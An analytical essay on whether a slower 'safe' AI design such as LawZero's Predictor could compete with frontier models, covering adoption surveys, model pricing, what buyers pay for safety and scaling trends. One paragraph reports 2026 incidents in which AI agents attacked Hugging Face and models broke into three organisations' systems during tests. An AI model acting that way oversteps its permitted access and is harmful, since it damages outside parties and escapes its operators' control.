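Many companies have yet to earn much from the AI they already have. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, found that executives at firms that mostly use AI reported little effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. American executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over the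 next three years, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026).

These firms may have more capability than they need, or they may not yet be able to use what they have. A firm that has not connected a model to its records, or trained anyone to check the results, would also get little from it, and would get no more from a better one. The two cases look alike in a survey. If a firm has enough capability, its need will stay where it is and a trailing design can catch up with it, but if it cannot yet use what it has, its need may jump once it solves the practical problems.

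The second explanation fits much of the evidence. MIT FutureTech describes a bank that wants to replace its customer service staff with a chatbot. The bank must first adapt a model to its own data, and if few customers will use the chatbot, that work isn't worth doing even if the AI is cheaper per conversation than a person. Demirer and colleagues write in the 2026 version of their study, quoted in asator's German newsletter *KI ist anders*, that the applications needed to turn models into usable products are still at a very early stage outside a few industries.

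Few firms have made much progress in adopting AI. A US Census Bureau survey, analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and 57% of those used it in three functions or fewer. The Atlanta Fed's figure for firms using AI is 78%. The two surveys probably differ in their respondents and in what counts as using AI, and the Census figure rises to 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

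Set-up costs could help a safe design by making its higher price matter less. Suppose a firm must spend $50,000 to prepare a task for automation and then has 10,000 jobs to run. If the frontier design costs 10 cents a job and the safe design costs $1, the totals are $51,000 and $60,000, so the safe design costs ten times as much per job but only 18% more overall.

This only works for a firm that has not yet chosen a design. Once it has spent the $50,000 on the frontier design, it compares $1,000 with $10,000 plus the cost of adapting and retesting its software. Because AI is spreading slowly, many firms have yet to choose, but more will do so every year, and so far they can only choose among standard models.

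### A market that is already served

Smaller disk drives succeeded partly because the established firms neglected the buyers who wanted them. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, already serve buyers who want cheaper models. Google sells its Flash models alongside its more expensive Pro models, and OpenAI sells Luna and Nano alongside Astra. When customers abandoned Fable 5, Anthropic kept most of their spending because it could offer them Opus 5. A buyer who no longer needs the best model can usually switch to a cheaper one from the same company.

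Open-weight models compete for the same buyers at even lower prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that these models cost 87% less than closed models with the same test scores. A safe design that matched a closed model in capability and price would therefore cost almost eight times as much as an equivalent open-weight model. If the safe design cost ten times as much as the closed model, it would cost 77 times as much as the open-weight one.

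The price of adequate performance is also falling quickly. A thousandfold fall in two years is about thirtyfold a year, compared with tenfold in most of the earlier examples. At that rate, a safe design that reaches a given capability one year after the frontier would enter a market where that capability costs about a thirtieth of its original price.

The thirtyfold figure may overstate how far the incumbents' technology has cut costs. It tracks the price of the cheapest model on offer at each date, and sellers can lower a price by accepting less profit. It also starts from GPT-4, which had little competition when it was new. Even if costs fell more slowly, a late entrant would still face rivals that had become much cheaper while it was catching up.

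A low price is not enough to attract users either. IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro cost less than 4 cents per million tokens in 2025, about a fiftieth of the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was used roughly one ten-thousandth as much. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to weaker performance, low visibility and a lack of connections to other software. A small safety organisation would probably have all three problems, even if its design were cheap to run.

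The easiest way into this market is to build on the models that already serve it. If a guardrail doubled the cost of running an open-weight model, the two together would still cost only about a quarter as much as a closed model with the same scores, and could easily undercut the frontier companies' larger models. The nearest rival would be the same open-weight model without the guardrail, at half the price, so a sale would depend on whether the buyer thought the guardrail was worth the difference.

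A design that does something different might avoid the comparison. TypeSafe AI's Jev is a specialised model that makes decisions inside other software and returns structured answers instead of free text. TechCentral.ie reports that nearly 13% of paying teams on Vercel's gateway tried it within a day, the fastest start of any model there. This shows that developers will try a model that cannot hold a conversation if it suits their software, though the figure doesn't measure how many teams kept using it. LawZero's Predictor would have a similarly narrow output, a probability that other software could act on.

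### What buyers pay for safety

Buyers pay for things that capability tests miss. Most of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025 came from closed models, although open-weight models with the same scores cost 87% less. Demirer and colleagues think the tests may overlook real differences in capability, or buyers may value a familiar brand, privacy and customer support. Any of these could explain why buyers pay nearly eight times as much for closed models, which is close to the cost ratio of ten used in the examples for a safe design.

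All of those benefits go to the buyer, but much of the benefit of a safe design would go to other people. Even users who would be hurt by mistakes do not reliably pay more to avoid them. Aubakirova and colleagues found above-average prices for work in finance and health, which they attribute to a need for accuracy. But Demirer and colleagues found that legal users paid only 16 cents per million tokens read, slightly less than people doing translation.

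The incidents of 2026 gave buyers a reason to reconsider paying for more capability. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway was 64% in August and had been at least 61% in every month since December. Astra's fast start in September came less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

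Some customers may have moved to open-weight models because they had lost trust in the leading companies. But price is enough to explain the move, and the average price on the gateway had begun falling in June, before either disclosure. The break-ins also happened during the companies' own tests, not in products that customers were using. Both of the main closed suppliers had one, so a customer who left OpenAI for Anthropic in protest would have gained little. The sales therefore show that buyers did not abandon the companies responsible, but we can infer little from them about what buyers would do if a clearly safer product of similar quality were on sale.

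The price elasticity for identical models gives a rough idea of what such a product would face if buyers placed no value on safety at all. If a seller multiplies its price by $m$, the share of its use that it keeps is

$$m^{-1.11}.$$

| Price compared with the same model elsewhere | Share of use the seller keeps |
|---|---|
| 10% higher | 90% |
| Twice as high | 46% |
| Ten times as high | 8% |

The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the day-to-day price changes used to make the estimate. Given statistical uncertainty alone, the tenfold figure could be anywhere from 3% to 21%, and more customers would probably leave if they had more time to react. The first row is more encouraging for guardrails. A seller whose guardrail added 10% to the price would lose about a tenth of its business even if customers thought the guardrail was worthless. A smaller loss would be evidence that customers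 were paying for safety.

Buyers might value safety more if it saved them money. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on AI and a guardrail would add $100,000. The company has little reason to pay that to protect strangers. But it would have a business reason to buy the guardrail if doing so cut its insurance premium by $150,000, or if a government customer refused to deal with it otherwise.

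## Whether diminishing returns will narrow the gap

Buyers would need less persuading if a safe design were almost as good as the frontier design. That could happen even if the safe design's cost ratio never fell, because each increase in computing power may improve AI systems less than the one before.

### The same cost ratio with a smaller gap

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Part of the loss is irreducible, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The reducible part falls as a power of the training computation $C$, so it equals $AC^{-\alpha}$, where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. A rival with $r$ times less computation has a reducible loss of $A(C/r)^{-\alpha}$, which leaves it behind by

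$$\Delta L = AC^{-\alpha}\left(r^{\alpha}-1\right).$$

If $r$ stays the same, so does the bracket, but the factor in front of it shrinks as $C$ grows.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05, the frontier design's reducible loss is 1.0 and the safe design has a tenth as much computation. The gap in loss is $10^{0.05}-1$, or 0.122. If both designs then get a thousand times as much computation, the frontier design's reducible loss falls to 0.71 and the gap to 0.086. The safe design still needs ten times as much computation to match the frontier design, but it predicts text nearly as well.

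This assumes that both designs follow the same curve. A design that ignored information useful for prediction would have a higher irreducible loss, so the gap would never fall below the difference between the two designs' irreducible losses.

### The argument for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that performance can converge even while the difference in computing power grows. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training a model, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and both developers benefit fully. Loss follows a published formula,

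$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7.$$

| Years | Leader's training budget | Meek developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

If $g_s$ is the yearly growth that both developers share and $g_i$ the growth in the leader's budget, the gap is widest after

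$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_s g_i)}{\ln g_s}\right)$$

years, which is about 3.3 years with these numbers. An older estimate of $\alpha$, 0.057, puts the peak at about nine years. After the peak, the leader has so little loss left to remove that even enormous budgets cannot stop the meek developer from getting closer.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also found that the best models on sale for between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best at any price. When they grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training computation, the gap seemed constant or growing, but they called the data inconclusive. The evidence for convergence is therefore stronger for people who buy access to models than for people who train them, including anyone developing an independent safe design.

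A small gap in loss can also be easy to notice. By the paper's formula, when the gap is widest, an ideal observer would need about 13 tokens of text to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts better. After 15 years, the observer would need about 79. The paper presents this increase as a sign of convergence, but 79 tokens is only a short paragraph.

They acknowledge that their argument works best when every model learns to predict the same body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and computer-generated training data, which can teach a model things that people never wrote down. Frontier companies now rely heavily on both.

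### Small errors in long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain why a tiny improvement can matter a great deal. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a system gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of $s$ is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A system that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the task can be about 693 steps long. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the system could complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

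To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish, although the researchers tested at most four sizes from each model family and did not try to fit a scaling law.

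Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted mistakes into a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes afterwards. Making the model larger did not prevent this, but letting it reason before each answer did.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions leading models of 2025 could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Gemini about 99.81%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step led to an 18-fold difference in length. The task is artificial, though, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

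The formula is also too pessimistic when a system can catch its mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers each step repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, and a million-step task is feasible even when the model gets nearly one step in ten wrong.

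A less accurate safe design could become more reliable with this method. Suppose a million-step task must succeed with 90% probability, and all the wrong votes on a step go to the same wrong answer. A model that is 99% accurate needs a lead of four, which takes about four votes per step. A model that is 90% accurate needs a lead of eight, which takes about ten. The second model makes ten times as many errors, and the task costs about 2.5 times as much. But this requires a task that divides into small steps and errors that are independent, because voting cannot correct a mistake that a model makes every time. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their own task and gained very little.

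### Measures that converge and measures that do not

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson noticed a mild form of the compounding problem, in which the leader's advantage lasted longer when a task required several correct answers in a row. In a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, they and two colleagues worked out which measures of performance show the gap between developers closing. If one developer's effective computation ($C$, computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows faster than another's, the gap disappears in the long run on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure without a limit, it disappears only if performance grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which is extremely slow.

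They give the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. She will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task he can, and he will always prefer the expensive model.

The follow-up illustrates this with METR's time horizons. One developer increases its spending threefold a year, and another keeps its budget constant from the release of GPT-4. With the constants the authors use, including a doubling of the leader's horizon every seven months, the results are:

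| | Three years after GPT-4 | Ten years after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's 50% time horizon | 3.5 hours | 14,000 hours |
| Fixed-budget developer's horizon | 42 minutes | 67 hours |
| Leader's success rate on one-hour tasks | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| Fixed-budget developer's success rate on one-hour tasks | 42% | 97% |

The gap on one-hour tasks almost disappears, while the ratio between the two horizons grows from 5 to about 200. These are stylised estimates, and METR's recent measurements show horizons doubling in less than seven months.

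A safe design with a constant cost ratio would do better than the fixed-budget developer, because its computation would grow as fast as the frontier's. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides figures for estimating its position. OpenAI's computing power and its models' time horizons both grew about 3.3-fold a year, while better algorithms multiplied effective computation by about a further 3.5 a year. These figures imply that the time horizon grows roughly as the square root of effective computation.

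A design with a tenth of the frontier's computation would then have a horizon about 3.2 times shorter, however much computation both used. When the frontier reached 10 hours, the safe design would reach about 3. After a thousandfold increase in computation for both, the frontier would reach about 316 hours and the safe design 100. The safe design's loss would be closer to the frontier's than before. The ratio of their horizons would be the same, but the difference in hours would be more than thirty times as large. The square root is a rough estimate from one company's history, but any power law gives a constant ratio.

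Diminishing returns therefore help a safe design most with fixed-length tasks that it can do almost perfectly. Buyers already need no more capability for most of these tasks. Diminishing returns help much less with projects that buyers would make longer if they could.

Where capabilities do converge, unsafe designs catch up as well as safe ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* warns that if a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, needs only a fixed level of performance, developers with small budgets will eventually reach it too. A safe design might catch up with the frontier on such an ability at the same time as many unsafe ones.

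### Whether the frontier is slowing down

The capability indices of 2026 show no slowdown. Epoch AI's index rose roughly 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has risen faster since. METR can no longer reliably measure the newest models' time horizons.

Capability scores can rise steadily even while each point takes more computation than the last. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on one scale, models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training computation. On such a scale, developers have to keep multiplying their computation to gain the same number of points each year. If a safe design always needs the same multiple of a standard design's computation to match its capability, it stays a constant number of points behind.

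The philosopher Toby Ord expects this to become harder to sustain. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning is a surprisingly inefficient use of computation and helps mainly by teaching models to reason for longer, which makes every answer more expensive. In February, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computation as the first stage of training. He therefore expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so the strong results of 2026 do not contradict him. He also expected time horizons to keep rising partly because companies would spend more on each task, and a test that ignores cost would not reveal that extra spending.

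*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that better algorithms and chips would still increase effective computation about 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without bigger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the most important new methods help mainly at large scale, and they think a limit on computing power could also substantially slow algorithmic progress.

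Whitfill and colleagues build a similar assumption into their forecast. In their model, experiments limit the discovery of better algorithms, so halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons. They acknowledge that this rules out runaway improvement in software. Progress might speed up even with the same number of chips if human work were the bottleneck in AI research and AI systems could replace much of it. Amodei takes this possibility seriously and has asked for a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

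Bengio thinks progress will probably continue. He told *The Guardian* that there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" but that stalling is "a minority scenario", according to Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*.

### Limits on power, chips, data and money

Some of the frontier's growth came from resources that existed before the boom. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Chipmakers could expand quickly because they already produced close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games. AI companies also started with a vast stock of digital text, which they can use up much faster than people can add to it. Reinforcement learning needs less human text, but Ord notes that it works mainly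 for tasks whose results a computer can check.

Electricity has become harder to get. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-centre capacity may be built in the near term. Developers are short of gas turbines, grid connections, permits and workers. In New Mexico, Oracle took legal steps to protect itself from the delay or cancellation of a large project after regulators blocked the gas pipeline meant to supply it.

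Chips are scarce too. According to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, the memory maker Micron already has contracts for more than three-quarters of its deliveries in its 2027 financial year. But OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same few customers, who can build data centres only so fast. The shortage could therefore end in a surplus.

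The companies are also borrowing heavily. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at more than $500 billion. It cites a report that OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a shortfall about 80% larger than earlier forecasts. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it to serve paying customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and free users, so a company short of money could save a lot by training less.

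None of this has yet shown up in the capability indices, and late data centres only postpone the computing power they add. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in computing growth might delay AI progress, using OpenAI's spending plans from 2025, in which computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They projected that AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Horizons have grown faster since then, so the dates are probably too late, but the forecast shows how a modest change in spending growth can delay capabilities by years.

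### What a slowdown would do to a safe design

Coal plants reached physical limits that did not apply to solar panels, but a shortage of chips or electricity would affect a safe design as well as the frontier. If both slowed equally, the cost ratio would stay the same and the time lag would grow. In the calculation by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, the leader's effective computation grows 14-fold a year, so a rival with a tenth as much is about 10 months behind. If budgets stopped growing and only chips and algorithms improved, effective computation would grow 3.9-fold a year and the same rival would be about 20 months behind.

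A shortage might also hurt the safe design more. Large companies can reserve chips years ahead, while a small developer has to buy what is left. Világgazdaság reports that lenders increasingly favour companies with steady income over those that depend on outside money. LawZero depends on outside money, but much of it comes from governments, which can keep paying when bond investors won't.

A limit on the leaders' budgets would help a safe design more. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the gap in loss would change little if the leader's spending stopped growing after five years. By their formula, the gap in year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. The gap in the length of tasks the models could complete would shrink much more. The leader would have about 580 times the meek developer's computation in year ten, instead of 340,000 times. If horizons grow as the square root of computation,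 the leader's horizon would be about 24 times as long as the meek developer's, instead of 580 times.

A safe design would gain the most ground from a limit that applies only to the way frontier companies train their models. LawZero's Predictor would learn from much the same text as frontier models, so a shortage of text would slow both. But its training does not reward it for getting results in the world. If Ord is right and reinforcement learning stops being worth its cost, frontier companies will lose a source of progress that the Predictor does not use.
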